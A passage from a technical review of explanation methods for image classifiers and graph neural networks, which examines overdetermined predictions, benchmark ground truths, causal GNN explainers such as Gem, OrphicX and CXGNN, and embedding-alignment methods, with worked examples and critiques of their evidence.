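An explanation may not be unique even when the program returns only one, because the program never reuses a feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and C are present, and all three are. There are three minimal sufficient sets: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. The program finds one of them, then stops because the remaining feature isn't sufficient by itself. Carter and colleagues write that the decision can be "unequivocally attributed" to the sets their method returns, but here the returned set leaves out a feature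 that matters as much as the two it includes.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into a grid of 49 patches. They then searched for small groups of patches, allowing some overlap between groups, on which the VGGNet classifier kept at least 90 per cent of its original confidence. For about 80 per cent of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough.

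Their counts are harder to use because two of their tables conflict. In one, photographs have an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets, and the most common number is two. In the other, which covers the same search, 79 per cent of photographs have exactly one. By the second table's lower figures, about 18 per cent of photographs have several sets with no shared patches, and at least 31 per cent have several if two sets may share one patch.

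Chockler and colleagues' tool, MULTEX, works without the grid. It ranks pixels by approximate responsibility, moves a circular "searchlight" over the image until the visible part gets the original label, and then removes the pixels not needed for that label. They tested the ResNet50 classifier on 3,923 ImageNet photographs, allowing no overlap between explanations. The table shows how the number of explanations changes with the confidence that each set of pixels must preserve.

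| Sufficient sets found | At least 90% of original confidence | Same top label, any confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 8% |
| 2 | 31% | 18% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |
| 4 or more | 4% | 47% |

The share of photographs with several explanations is 48 per cent or 92 per cent, depending on a setting the researcher chooses. It also depends on the search method, since at the 90 per cent threshold the grid search of Shitole and colleagues found several sets for only 30 per cent of the same photographs.

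Keeping the top label is a weak requirement, because the model's confidence can still fall sharply. Kelly and Chockler show an image of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with 0.6 confidence. A tiny set of pixels was sufficient for the same label, but with only 0.04 confidence. A larger set that was both sufficient and necessary gave about 0.76, more than the whole image. Matching the original confidence took 82 per cent of the image.

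Some of these extra sets may also be fragments that trigger a different cause. Chockler and colleagues found three sufficient sets in a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labelled "racket". Two included part of the racket, but the third was a piece of the player's shorts, and it had the highest confidence, 0.25. They present this as an error that a single explanation could have missed. The result is good evidence that the network associates tennis clothing with rackets, but weaker evidence that the shorts contributed to this prediction. Covering only the racket would test that better.

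A network's architecture seems to affect how many alternative explanations its predictions have. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found that older convolutional networks could often reach a confident prediction from any of several small groups of image parts, while transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, used more parts jointly. Chockler and colleagues also found fewer alternative explanations for a transformer, but in their tests ConvNeXt behaved like ResNet50, an older convolutional network.

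### Benchmarks with one official answer

Overdetermination is a problem for benchmarks that compare an explainer's output with a single "true" explanation. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) identified this as the problem of redundant evidence in tests of GNN explainers. As *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes it, an explainer can score badly for returning a correct explanation that differs from the benchmark's.

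The problem also arises within a single motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that if part of a motif is enough for the right output, we shouldn't expect an explainer to return all of it. The house motif used in many benchmarks is a square with a triangle for a roof, and a network might need only the roof to recognise it. The roof has three of the house's six edges, so an explainer that correctly reported this network's reliance on the roof would find only half of what the benchmark counts as the correct explanation.

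A network may also not use a motif at all. If its task is to distinguish two motifs, it can detect one and predict the other class by default. An explainer then can't find the second motif, because the network doesn't detect it.

Evaluations can avoid redundant evidence by leaving out ambiguous cases. In the infection benchmark, which is included in Faber and colleagues' code, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the true explanation is the shortest path between them. If two paths are equally short, either one is enough to explain the label. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) therefore tests its path-finding method only on nodes with a single shortest path. This makes the scores meaningful, but they don't measure how the method handles overdetermined labels.

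Leaving out ambiguous inputs doesn't help if the network has learned a different rule. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of GNN on four artificial datasets, and all three classified every graph correctly. In one dataset, the network must tell graphs with a house from graphs with a five-node cycle. A house has one more edge than the cycle, which raises the average number of neighbours per node from 2 to 2.08. A network can therefore get every answer right by using this average, without recognising either shape. The same shortcut works on two of the other datasets.

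Fontanesi and colleagues then compared explanations with both rules, using a score where 1 is a perfect match and about 0.5 is chance. For a GESN, a network whose message-passing weights stay untrained, explanations on the house-or-cycle dataset scored 0.77 for the motif and 1.00 for the nodes with many neighbours. For a GIN, a standard trained GNN, explanations from Integrated Gradients scored 1.00 for the motif and 0.41 for the neighbour rule. So a benchmark that counts only the motif as correct would give a good explanation of the GESN a lower score than it deserves.

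They conclude that the GESN learned the neighbour rule and the two trained networks learned the motif. The conclusion about the trained networks is less certain, because on the same dataset, explanations of the third network matched the neighbour rule better than the motif with both of the explainers they relied on. They also use explainers to discover the networks' rules, which assumes that the explainers are faithful. Adding edges away from the motif would test the networks directly, because it changes the average number of neighbours without changing the motif's shape.

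### List every sufficient set, or find the one that operated?

When a prediction is overdetermined, the natural response is to list all the minimal sufficient sets. These sets are {A} and {B} for the OR model and {A, B} for the AND model, so the user can see the difference that Shapley values don't show.

Shitole and colleagues tested whether seeing several sufficient sets helps people predict a network's confidence. They showed students a classified photograph and two versions with different parts covered, and asked which version the network would classify with more confidence. Students who saw a single heatmap got an average of 5.3 or 5.4 out of ten questions right, depending on the type of heatmap, which is about what guessing would give. Students who saw a diagram of several sufficient sets, with the drop in confidence from removing each patch, averaged 8.6. In a follow-up, students who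 saw the sufficient sets without the removals did significantly worse than those who saw the full diagram, so showing the sets alone may not be enough.

A complete list of explanations is often infeasible to compute. Chockler and colleagues prove that n features can have as many as n-choose-⌊n/2⌋ minimal sufficient sets, which is 126 for the nine bonds of the toy molecule and about 63 trillion for a grid of 49 patches. A classifier that checks whether at least half of a picture is green would reach this limit on an all-green picture. Real counts seem far smaller, but finding even one exact set is intractable in general, and finding a second is no easier. Practical tools therefore return a sample of the sets, which depends on their search method and their rules about overlap.

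The alternative is to look for the cause that actually operated. This makes sense for preemption, where the main detector started the sprinklers and the backup did not, because a list of sufficient sets would wrongly treat the two detectors alike. Finding the operative cause requires evidence from inside the network, such as a comparison of its internal representations of the fragment and the full graph. But when two causes contribute equally, as when a network adds up evidence from both groups and either would have been enough, there is no single operative cause, and an explainer that must return one will choose arbitrarily. A network may also contain duplicate circuits that respond to the same group, so finding one active mechanism doesn't rule out another.

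Which explanation is better depends on what the user plans to do with it. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with a low income and missed payments, either of which is enough for refusal. An applicant who hears only about income could get a better-paid job and be refused again, so the applicant needs to know both reasons, even if the model checks income first and never gets to the payments. An engineer trying to repair the model needs to know that order, because if the income check were disabled, the model would go on to check payments.

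## Do explainers that estimate causal effects avoid these errors?

Explainers that estimate causal effects avoid confounding if they change the model's input and run the model again. Even then, they can miss a cause if a backup would produce the same output without it. Other explainers base their causal claims on an assumed diagram, and one of them never runs the model.

### Deleting one edge at a time

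Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced Gem, which borrows its idea of cause from the economist Clive Granger. As *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) explains, one time series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. A falling barometer would pass this test for storms, although barometers don't cause storms. Gem adapts the idea to a trained model f as follows:

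1. Run f on the whole graph and compute its loss L(y, f(G)), where y is the true label.
2. Delete one edge e, run f again and record the change in loss, Δₑ = L(y, f(G∖e)) − L(y, f(G)). Do this for each edge separately.
3. Keep the K edges with the highest scores. For molecules, also require these edges to be connected.
4. Train a graph auto-encoder to predict the results from the graph, so that it can explain new graphs without any deletions.

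Behnam and Wang (2024) object in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* that Granger causality can't tell cause from effect. The objection is fair for forecasting but not for Gem's second step. Deleting an edge and rerunning f is an intervention, so the causal direction is known and nothing confounds the result.

Gem's main weakness is that it deletes edges one at a time. Suppose the toy molecule has a second nitro group, and f outputs 0.90 if at least one group is intact and 0.05 if neither is. Deleting any single bond leaves the output at 0.90, so every bond scores zero, although breaking both groups would raise the loss from 0.11 to 3.00. In a real network the scores wouldn't be exactly zero, but that could make the explanation worse. If deleting a carbon–carbon bond lowered the output to 0.88, that bond would score 0.02 and outrank both nitro groups.

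Lin and colleagues add rules such as connectedness because they recognise that the contributions of edges aren't independent. Requiring connectedness makes an explanation look more like a chemical group, but it can't recover an effect that the deletions didn't measure.

Using the true label causes a separate problem when f is wrong. Suppose the original toy molecule, with one nitro group, is actually harmless. The loss is then −log 0.10 = 2.30. Deleting a nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers the output to 0.60 and the loss to 0.92, so the bond scores −1.39. The bonds most responsible for the mistake therefore rank last. Measuring the loss against f's own prediction would fix this.

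Gem's main advantage is speed. Once trained, it took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with house motifs, compared with 265 for GNNExplainer. Its accuracy is harder to judge. Lin and colleagues measured how often f made the same prediction from the explanation alone. On MUTAG, with 15 edges kept, it did so 66.3 per cent of the time for Gem and 67.1 per cent for GNNExplainer, although 15 edges is about half of an average molecule in that dataset. The test also measures whether the explanation is sufficient for the prediction, whereas Gem's scores measure what happens after a deletion.

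### Comparing potential outcomes

*CIExplainer++* (Caldas, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the potential-outcome framework, which defines a treatment's effect as the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. In medicine, a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers see only one outcome and need assumptions to estimate the other. With a trained model, we can observe both outcomes by running it on the graph with and without the part being tested.

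CIExplainer perturbs the graph and searches for the subgraph with the highest causal effect on the prediction. A second method, G2TeXplainer, turns that subgraph into a written explanation. This work follows a workshop paper by Kumar and Soares (2024), *Causal Inference Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, which applied a causal explainer to medical referrals.

Measuring the effect of a whole subgraph can solve the redundancy problem, but only if the search includes removing both causes together. If the search added one bond at a time to the set it removes, the first bond from either nitro group would have no measured effect, so the search might never get to removing both groups.

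CIExplainer scored 92.9 per cent on BA-Shapes and 75.0 per cent on BA-2motifs, but only 17.5 per cent on MUTAG. The score is intersection over union, the size of the overlap between the explanation and the official answer divided by the size of the two combined. The low score on MUTAG doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations are unfaithful. If f relied on all nine bonds of the original toy molecule and the official answer listed only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, a perfectly faithful explanation would score 22 per cent.

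### One molecule or a cohort?

*CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that effects measured on a single graph are too unstable to trust. In one example, deleting a carbon–carbon bond from a mutagenic molecule had an effect of 0.35, but the average effect across similar molecules was 0.03 (p = 0.5). The paper concludes that the bond is spurious and that the molecule's two nitro groups explain the prediction.

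The cohort consists of altered copies of the molecule, not of other molecules from the dataset. CastX works in four steps:

1. Make the copies by randomly adding or removing edges, while preserving properties such as connectedness.
2. Delete the edge under test from every copy and average the change in a score for the original prediction.
3. Train an agent by reinforcement learning to prune the graph one edge at a time. The agent earns more when the average change is close to zero, when it varies little between copies, and when the remaining graph still gets the correct label.
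4. Test each edge by pooling the scores from copies with and without it, then shuffling them many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Keep the edge if this is below 0.1.

Both numbers for the carbon–carbon bond can be correct, because one is the bond's effect in this molecule and the other is its average effect across slightly changed copies. An effect of 0.35 in one copy out of ten and zero in the others would average 0.035. Someone asking why f classified this particular molecule as mutagenic needs the 0.35, while someone looking for a pattern that holds under small changes would prefer the average.

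Yu and colleagues' proof that cohort effects are more faithful assumes too much. They write the prediction for graph i as g(S) + εᵢ, where S is a pattern that all the graphs share and εᵢ is individual variation. They then assume that deleting an edge leaves g(S) unchanged, so a single-graph effect is only a difference between two ε terms, which averaging over the cohort removes. This assumption holds only if the deleted edge isn't part of S. Deleting a bond from a nitro group that f relies on does change g(S), and an explainer should find that change. If the assumption held for every edge, every cohort effect would shrink towards zero.

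Their second proof correctly shows that an average over many graphs varies no more than a single effect does, but this concerns how precisely we can estimate an average. The single-graph effect has no sampling error, since f returns the same output every time.

Averaging over altered copies could help with redundant causes. Suppose each bond in the molecule with two nitro groups survives in a copy with probability 0.9. Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a group then survive 81 per cent of the time. Deleting a bond from one group matters when that group was intact and the other was already broken, which happens in 0.81 × 0.19 = 15 per cent of copies. The average drop in output is about 0.13, whereas deleting the bond from the original molecule has no effect. But each oxygen in a nitro group has only one bond, so removing it disconnects the oxygen, and a strict rule that copies must stay connected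 would exclude these copies.

A p-value of 0.5 doesn't show that a bond has no effect, because the test may have used too few copies to detect one. And if 30 irrelevant bonds each had a 10 per cent chance of passing the test, about three would end up in the explanation.

Yu and colleagues tested what the cohort adds by comparing CastX with a version that uses single-graph effects. They measured how often f's prediction stayed the same on fragments of various sizes and summarised this as a score out of 1. The cohort version scored 0.95 against 0.93 on mutagenicity, 0.55 against 0.52 on Reddit discussions and 0.92 against 0.90 on graphs of objects in photographs. These gains are small, and they come from a sufficiency test on bare fragments.

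### Intervening on learned factors

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, criticise Gem for treating edges as independent. Their explainer, OrphicX, intervenes on a few learned factors instead:

1. Encode each node as 16 numbers. Treat three of them as causal factors and the other 13 as spurious ones.
2. Hold the causal factors fixed, vary the spurious factors and the node attributes, generate the edges of a graph from the factors, and run f on the result. Average the outputs over many such graphs.
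3. Repeat this for other values of the causal factors and compute the information flow, which measures how much these factors affect the output.
4. Train the encoder and generator to increase the flow. Penalise unrealistic graphs, large explanations and explanations on which f's output differs from its output on the full graph.
5. Convert the causal factors into a mask that selects edges of the original graph.

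The diagram behind this method treats the node attributes X as a confounder of the causal factors Z and the prediction y. OrphicX therefore uses the back-door formula,

P(y | do(Z)) = Σ_X P(y | Z, X) · P(X).

Information flow is mutual information computed from these interventional probabilities. Since the attributes are inputs to f, we can set them, and averaging over them is valid for the same reason as marginal averaging in Shapley values. It also has the same drawback, because it may combine a generated set of bonds with the atoms of a different molecule.

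Molecules pose a further difficulty because their node attributes record which element each atom is, and so help determine whether a molecule has a nitro group. Averaging over the attributes therefore treats part of the cause as a nuisance variable.

OrphicX does intervene, but on factors in its own generator, which are not part of f. A large flow means that changing these factors changes the generated graphs in ways that affect f's output. It doesn't establish that the edges selected in the last step are responsible. The main check on those edges is the penalty for changing f's output, which is the usual search for a sufficient subgraph. If a molecule has two redundant nitro groups, the size penalty favours returning only one.

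Lin and colleagues tested the factors by adding noise to them. The strongest noise reduced accuracy from 93.5 to 82.6 per cent when added to the causal factors, but only to 92.6 per cent when added to the spurious ones. Training had concentrated the influence in the causal factors, so this result mostly confirms that the training worked.

They also made harder versions of MUTAG and NCI1, a dataset of compounds screened against cancer cells. They divided each dataset into two clusters by node attributes, trained the explainer on the larger cluster and tested it on the other. This gave 3,671 MUTAG graphs for training and validation and 665 for testing. The table gives the percentage of explanations on which f kept its original prediction.

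| Edges kept | MUTAG, original split | MUTAG, harder split | NCI1, original split | NCI1, harder split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.2 | 67.1 | 77.1 | 71.6 |
| 80% | 78.8 | 71.5 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| 90% | 83.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 87.3 |

Lin and colleagues call this robust, but a ten-point drop on MUTAG is substantial, and the results are best when the explanation is nearly the whole graph. They report no results for other explainers on the harder splits, and none for OrphicX without the back-door adjustment, so we can't tell whether the adjustment helped.

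The same paper reports 64.7 per cent for Gem on BA-Shapes with five edges, while the original Gem paper reported 93.4 per cent for the same dataset and explanation size. This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about comparisons between explainers.

### Fitting a causal model to the graph

Behnam and Wang regard Gem and OrphicX as merely inspired by causality, and present their own CXGNN as the first truly causal explainer for GNNs. It uses neural causal models, which are structural causal models with neural networks as equations. The procedure is:

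1. Choose a node and treat it and its neighbours up to two steps away as variables in a causal model. Add random hidden variables for the effects of nodes and edges.
2. Train a small network to predict the chosen node's label from these hidden variables.
3. Compute the label's expected value under the trained model, which Behnam and Wang call the node's expressivity.
4. Repeat this for every node and return the neighbourhood of the node with the highest expressivity.

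None of these steps runs f. CXGNN intervenes inside the newly fitted model, so it would return the same explanation for any two GNNs that gave the graph the same label.

The causal structure is also an assumption. CXGNN treats the graph's edges as causal links between node labels, but a bond between two atoms doesn't mean that one atom's label causes the other's. Behnam and Wang justify the structure by matching its hidden variables to the messages in a GNN, but a trained GNN computes its messages from the input, so they aren't random hidden causes.

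The paper's worked example also contains an error. It calculates the probability of A = 1 under do(C = 1) as 0.58 by adding a probability of 0.25 from cases where C is 1 to a probability of 0.33 from cases where C is 0. The intervention sets C to 1 in every case, so the second term should not be included. Adding probabilities from different conditions can also give a total above 1.

On six artificial datasets with 500 test graphs each, CXGNN recovered the exact motif in 44 to 100 per cent of graphs, while Gem never exceeded 6 per cent and OrphicX never exceeded 43 per cent. But CXGNN trains on node labels that already identify the motif, with 1 for nodes in it and 0 for the rest, and then looks for the node with the highest expected label.

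Some of the figures also contradict each other. On trees with houses attached, Behnam and Wang report exact matches for 99.4 per cent of graphs. In an exact match, every returned node belongs to the motif, so the average share of returned nodes in the motif should be at least 99.4 per cent, but they report 61.7 per cent.

On two molecular datasets, CXGNN matched the official explanation in 67 and 75 per cent of cases, but only under a looser criterion. An explanation counted as a match if it lay entirely inside the official one and was at least 60 per cent of its size. These figures also conflict with the reported shares of correct nodes, which were only 21 and 16 per cent.

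CXGNN can also miss redundant causes, because it returns a single neighbourhood. If two nitro groups are far apart in a molecule, it can't include both.

### Which causal claims follow from interventions?

The explainers differ in what they change, so their results support different claims.

| Explainer | What it changes | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Gem, before training | One edge of the input | Deleting this edge changes f's loss by this amount |
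| Gem, after training | Nothing | Deleting these edges would probably have a large effect |
| CIExplainer | Part of the input | Removing this part changes f's prediction by this amount |
| CastX | One edge in each altered copy | Deleting this edge has this average effect across the copies |
| OrphicX | Factors in its own generator | Graphs generated from these factors get these predictions from f |
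| CXGNN | Variables in a fitted model | One variable affects another if the assumed structure is correct |

The methods in the first four rows need no assumed causal graph, although the second depends on how well the auto-encoder generalises. OrphicX also runs f, but on graphs from its own generator, and it needs an assumed causal diagram to classify factors as causal or spurious. CXGNN's claims depend entirely on the assumed structure.

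An assumed causal graph can be appropriate when the aim is to explain the world. *CIDER* (2024) has this aim because biologists and physicists often want to know why something happens. Data alone usually can't show why, so some causal assumptions are unavoidable.

We can check which kind of explanation we have by replacing f with a network that gives the same labels for a different reason. Fontanesi and colleagues trained networks like this. Some seemed to detect a house, while another counted neighbours. Deletion effects can differ between such networks, but CXGNN's explanation would stay the same.

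## Can a model's internal representations show which rationale it used?

Zhao and colleagues ran GNNExplainer twice on a film review labelled "positive", which says that *Sweet Home Alabama* won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. One run returned "definitely win some hearts" as the explanation, and the other returned "win academy awards".

The Academy Awards explanation looks wrong, since the review mentions the awards only as a concession. But without the negation before them, the words "win academy awards" sound like praise, so they may be enough to produce a positive label when they are the network's only input. The network may also have ignored the negation in the full review and counted the awards in the film's favour. The label is the same either way, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

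Zhao and colleagues therefore compare the vectors in the network's middle layers for a fragment and the full graph. The vectors should be similar if both get their label for the same reason. This comparison can catch false explanations that checking the label alone would miss. But similar vectors don't guarantee the same reason, and the mathematical argument for the method contains a mistake.

### Two sources of false explanations

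Zhao and colleagues' causal diagram connects the input graph G to the predicted label Ŷ by two paths. In the first, G → C → Ŷ, the network extracts the discriminative factors C, the patterns it has learned to use, and predicts the label from them. In the second, G ← S → Ŷ, an environment variable S, such as the overall distribution of graphs, affects both which graphs occur and the network's prediction.

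They derive two sources of false explanations from this diagram. A fragment may be so unlike the training data that the network's output for it is unreliable, as when deleting bonds leaves an invalid molecule. Or a fragment may activate different factors C than the full graph does but still get the same label. The usual search only checks the label, so it can't detect either problem. They add that poor training makes both problems worse.

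For one fixed network, the shift is a mediator rather than a confounder. This fits the paper's description of the network as an encoder, which turns the graph into vectors called embeddings, and a classifier, which turns the embeddings into a label. An unfamiliar fragment affects the label by moving its embedding away from those the classifier has learned to handle.

### Matching the embeddings

The remedy is to add a second term to the usual search:

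minimise −log P(Ŷ = ŷ | G′) + λ · L_align.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The alignment loss L_align is small when the fragment's embeddings match the full graph's at each layer, and λ sets its weight. Zhao and colleagues added the alignment loss to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer without changing the rest of either method.

They tried four ways to measure how closely an embedding h from the full graph matches the corresponding embedding h′ from the fragment. For whole-graph classification, both are averages over nodes after pooling.

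- **Distance:** Add up the squared distances ‖h − h′‖² over the layers.
- **Anchors:** Run the network on other graphs from the dataset, sort the embeddings into about 20 clusters, and use the centre of each cluster as an anchor. Describe h and h′ by their distances to the anchors, and add up the squared differences between the two descriptions.
- **Gaussian mixture:** Use the same centres, but turn the distances into probabilities of belonging to each cluster. The probability for centre aₖ is proportional to exp(−‖h − aₖ‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Compare the two sets of probabilities by their KL divergence, Σ p′ₖ log(p′ₖ/pₖ), which is zero when they are identical.
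- **Mutual information:** Train a small network to recognise embeddings that belong together. Its matching pairs consist of an embedding and a copy with some neurons randomly switched off, and its mismatched pairs come from different nodes. The loss falls as this network becomes more confident that h and h′ match.

Anchors make the loss depend on how the training graphs vary. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the full graph is at (0, 0), and the cluster centres are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Fragments at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from the full graph. But the anchor loss is 2 for the fragment at (1, 0), which has moved towards one centre and away from the other, and only about 0.05 for the fragment at (0, 1), which is still equally far from both.

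The Gaussian measure ignores the second direction completely. If the fragment at (0, 1) moved to (0, 100), it would still be equally far from both centres, so both probabilities would stay at one half and the loss would stay at zero. The anchor measure would detect the move, with a loss of over 18,000. The networks in the experiments had embeddings of 64 numbers. With 20 centres, the Gaussian measure ignores movement in at least 45 of the 64 directions. A fragment could therefore be far from every training graph and still count as a perfect match, although detecting unfamiliar fragments was one of the two reasons for alignment.

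Zhao and colleagues prefer the Gaussian measure partly because they calculate that an anchor's pull grows with distance. This is true of squared distances, but their anchor formula uses unsquared distances, so the pull is the same at every distance.

### Analysis: the new objective equals the old one

Zhao and colleagues also argue that alignment follows from a better definition of what an explainer should look for. The following check of their derivation is this report's own analysis, not a published objection.

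The usual search maximises I(G′; Ŷ), the information that the fragment carries about the label. We can split this into a part that the full graph shares and a part that it doesn't:

I(G′; Ŷ) = I(G; G′; Ŷ) + I(G′; Ŷ | G).

The last term measures the information the fragment adds about the label once the full graph is known. Zhao and colleagues say false explanations can fall in this region, so they propose maximising only the three-way term I(G; G′; Ŷ).

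But the label is the network's output for G. Anyone who knows G can run the network and get the label, so a fragment adds no information about it. Therefore I(G′; Ŷ | G) = 0 however the explainer chooses the fragment, even at random. The new objective is meant to exclude this quantity, but because it is always zero, maximising the three-way term is the same as maximising I(G′; Ŷ).

The alignment term comes from a later step. They expand the three-way term, correctly, as

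I(G; G′; Ŷ) = I(G′; Ŷ) + I(G; G′) + H(G′ | G, Ŷ) − H(G′).

They then drop the two entropy terms, arguing that these depend closely on the size limit for explanations. This leaves I(G′; Ŷ) + I(G; G′), and the second term becomes the alignment loss. But the dropped terms add up to −I(G′; G, Ŷ). This equals −I(G; G′) because Ŷ adds no information beyond G, so the dropped terms would have cancelled the alignment term exactly.

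In a small example, molecules differ only in whether they have a nitro group and whether they have a ring, and all four combinations are equally common. The network predicts "mutagenic" exactly when there is a nitro group. One explainer reports only whether the nitro group is present, while another also reports whether the ring is present.

| Quantity, in bits | Nitro group only | Nitro group and ring |
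|---|---|---|
| I(G′; Ŷ) | 1 | 1 |
| I(G; G′) | 1 | 2 |
| H(G′ given G and Ŷ) − H(G′) | −1 | −2 |
| Full objective | 1 | 1 |
| Objective without the entropy terms | 2 | 3 |

The full objective gives both explainers the same score. Without the entropy terms, the explainer that includes the ring scores better, although the network doesn't use rings. Only a separate size limit would exclude the ring from the explanation.

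Other researchers penalise the same quantity instead of rewarding it. Self-interpretable GNNs choose a subgraph, then use it to classify the graph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, GSAT, penalises the information that the explanation shares with the full graph. The penalty is meant to keep explanations minimal.

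The information terms also don't involve the network's middle layers. If every molecule with a nitro group had a chlorine atom and no other molecule did, reporting the chlorine would get the same score in every row of the table as reporting the nitro group, whichever one the network used. The middle layers are involved only when Zhao and colleagues replace the graphs with embeddings, assuming that the embeddings represent the graphs well. Any advantage in finding the network's rationale has to come from this replacement.

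### Analysis: why alignment may still help

Alignment is stricter than keeping the label, because a fragment has to reproduce many numbers instead of one. Suppose the last layer before the output has three units. The first detects nitro groups, the second detects amino groups, and the third mistakenly turns on when the input is only a carbon–chlorine pair. The network predicts "mutagenic" if any unit is on. A molecule with an amino group and a chlorine atom produces (0, 1, 0). The amino group alone also produces (0, 1, 0), while the carbon–chlorine pair alone produces (0, 0, 1). Both fragments keep the label, but only the amino group reproduces the full molecule's values.

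In this way, alignment could reject a false explanation like the chlorine in the example by Fang and colleagues. It can also help when a prediction has several causes. A molecule with both a nitro and an amino group produces (1, 1, 0). Either group alone is at a squared distance of 1 from that, and only the two together match it exactly.

The usual search gains little from finding the second group. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, call this the problem of diminishing returns. In their example, a restaurant review says that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much, and either remark is enough to predict a positive label. Suppose each remark adds 3 to the log odds, starting from even odds. The first remark then lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.05, and the second lowers it by less than another 0.05. The alignment loss doesn't level off this way,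 because a missing cause still leaves a gap between the embeddings.

But alignment can also favour parts of the graph that the network doesn't use. After one round of message passing, the vector of the carbon next to a nitro group includes messages from its neighbours in the ring, so deleting the ring bonds changes the vector even if the ring has no effect on the output. Because the full graph always matches itself perfectly, alignment favours larger explanations, while the size penalty favours smaller ones. When Zhao and colleagues increased λ from 0.001 to 1,000, agreement with the benchmark's explanations first improved and then got worse. On Tree-Grid, an artificial tree with small grids attached, three of the four measures were best with λ around 1.

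The method also assumes that later layers will treat two graphs similarly if their embeddings are close. Zhao and colleagues call this assumption safe, but a small difference in a direction that the classifier weights heavily can change the label. Each message-passing layer in a GNN also uses the graph's edges, and the fragment has fewer of them, so two graphs can match at one layer and differ at the next. This is a good reason to align all the layers.

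Distances between representations can be misleading. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A squared distance in such a layer would mostly measure the easy feature, so a fragment could lose the hard feature and still look like a close match.

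Comparisons between networks were misleading too. Networks trained on several hard tasks had representations more similar to those of networks trained on easy tasks than to each other's. Lampinen and colleagues accept that a pattern of activity represents something only if we can reliably read that information from it and if changing the pattern changes the network's behaviour as expected. Measuring how similar two networks' representations are doesn't test the second condition, because that requires changing the activations.

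### Agreement with the benchmarks

The main experiments used a three-layer GNN on each of five datasets. On four of them, Zhao and colleagues used AUROC to compare edge scores with the official explanations. This is the same measure as the AUC in the MixupExplainer experiments, but given as a percentage, so a random ranking would get 50. The table shows the plain explainers, the simplest version of alignment, and the Gaussian version, which did best in most tests.

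| Explainer | BA-Shapes | Tree-Grid | Infection | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 93.1 | 86.2 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| GNNExplainer, distance | 95.3 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 76.3 |
| GNNExplainer, Gaussian | 96.7 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 79.3 |
| PGExplainer | 96.9 | 92.7 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| PGExplainer, distance | 97.2 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 92.8 |
| PGExplainer, Gaussian | 99.2 | 96.4 | 92.5 | 95.9 |

Alignment helped both explainers on every dataset. The largest gain was for PGExplainer on MUTAG, from 83.7 to 95.9, and aligning by plain distance accounted for 9.1 of those 12.2 points. So most of that gain came from matching the embeddings rather than from taking the distribution of graphs into account.

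Some of the gain may also come from tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose λ separately for each dataset and tested the explainers on all instances, including any they used to choose λ. Baseline scores also vary between studies. Plain GNNExplainer scored 74.9 on MUTAG in their study but 54 in the MixupExplainer experiments, a difference larger than any gain from alignment.

For MUTAG, the official explanations are the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. A well-trained network may not follow the official explanations, although Zhao and colleagues justify the comparison by saying that it should. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports a network trained on an artificial motif dataset whose score fell when the researchers deleted edges outside the motif. They concluded that the network had learned spurious correlations.

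A removal test gives more direct evidence because it runs the network. Zhao and colleagues deleted edges in order of their scores on Tree-Grid and on Graph-SST5, the film-review dataset. The network's accuracy fell faster when the explainers were aligned, which suggests that alignment made them better at finding edges the network needed. However, the test used plain deletion, so unfamiliar inputs may have contributed to the drop.

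### More consistent explanations

Zhao and colleagues measured consistency by running each explainer five times and counting the differences between the resulting sets of top edges. The Gaussian version reduced the average number of differences in the top six edges as follows.

| Explainer and dataset | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, Tree-Grid | 4.39 | 2.13 |
| PGExplainer, Tree-Grid | 1.38 | 0.13 |
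| GNNExplainer, MUTAG | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| PGExplainer, MUTAG | 3.42 | 1.15 |

If replacing one edge with another counts as two differences, GNNExplainer changed about two of its six edges between runs on Tree-Grid, and alignment reduced this to about one. With alignment, PGExplainer returned nearly the same six edges every time. Alignment helped GNNExplainer much less on MUTAG, where the explainer still changed almost two edges.

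These results show that alignment makes explanations more stable, but not that it makes them more faithful. Alignment gives every run the same extra target, regardless of its random starting mask, and almost any fixed target would bring the runs closer together. Aligning the fragments with the embeddings of an unrelated graph, or with those from an untrained copy of the network, would be one way to test this. If the runs agreed just as well, the gain in consistency would not be evidence about the network's reasons. Zhao and colleagues report no such control.

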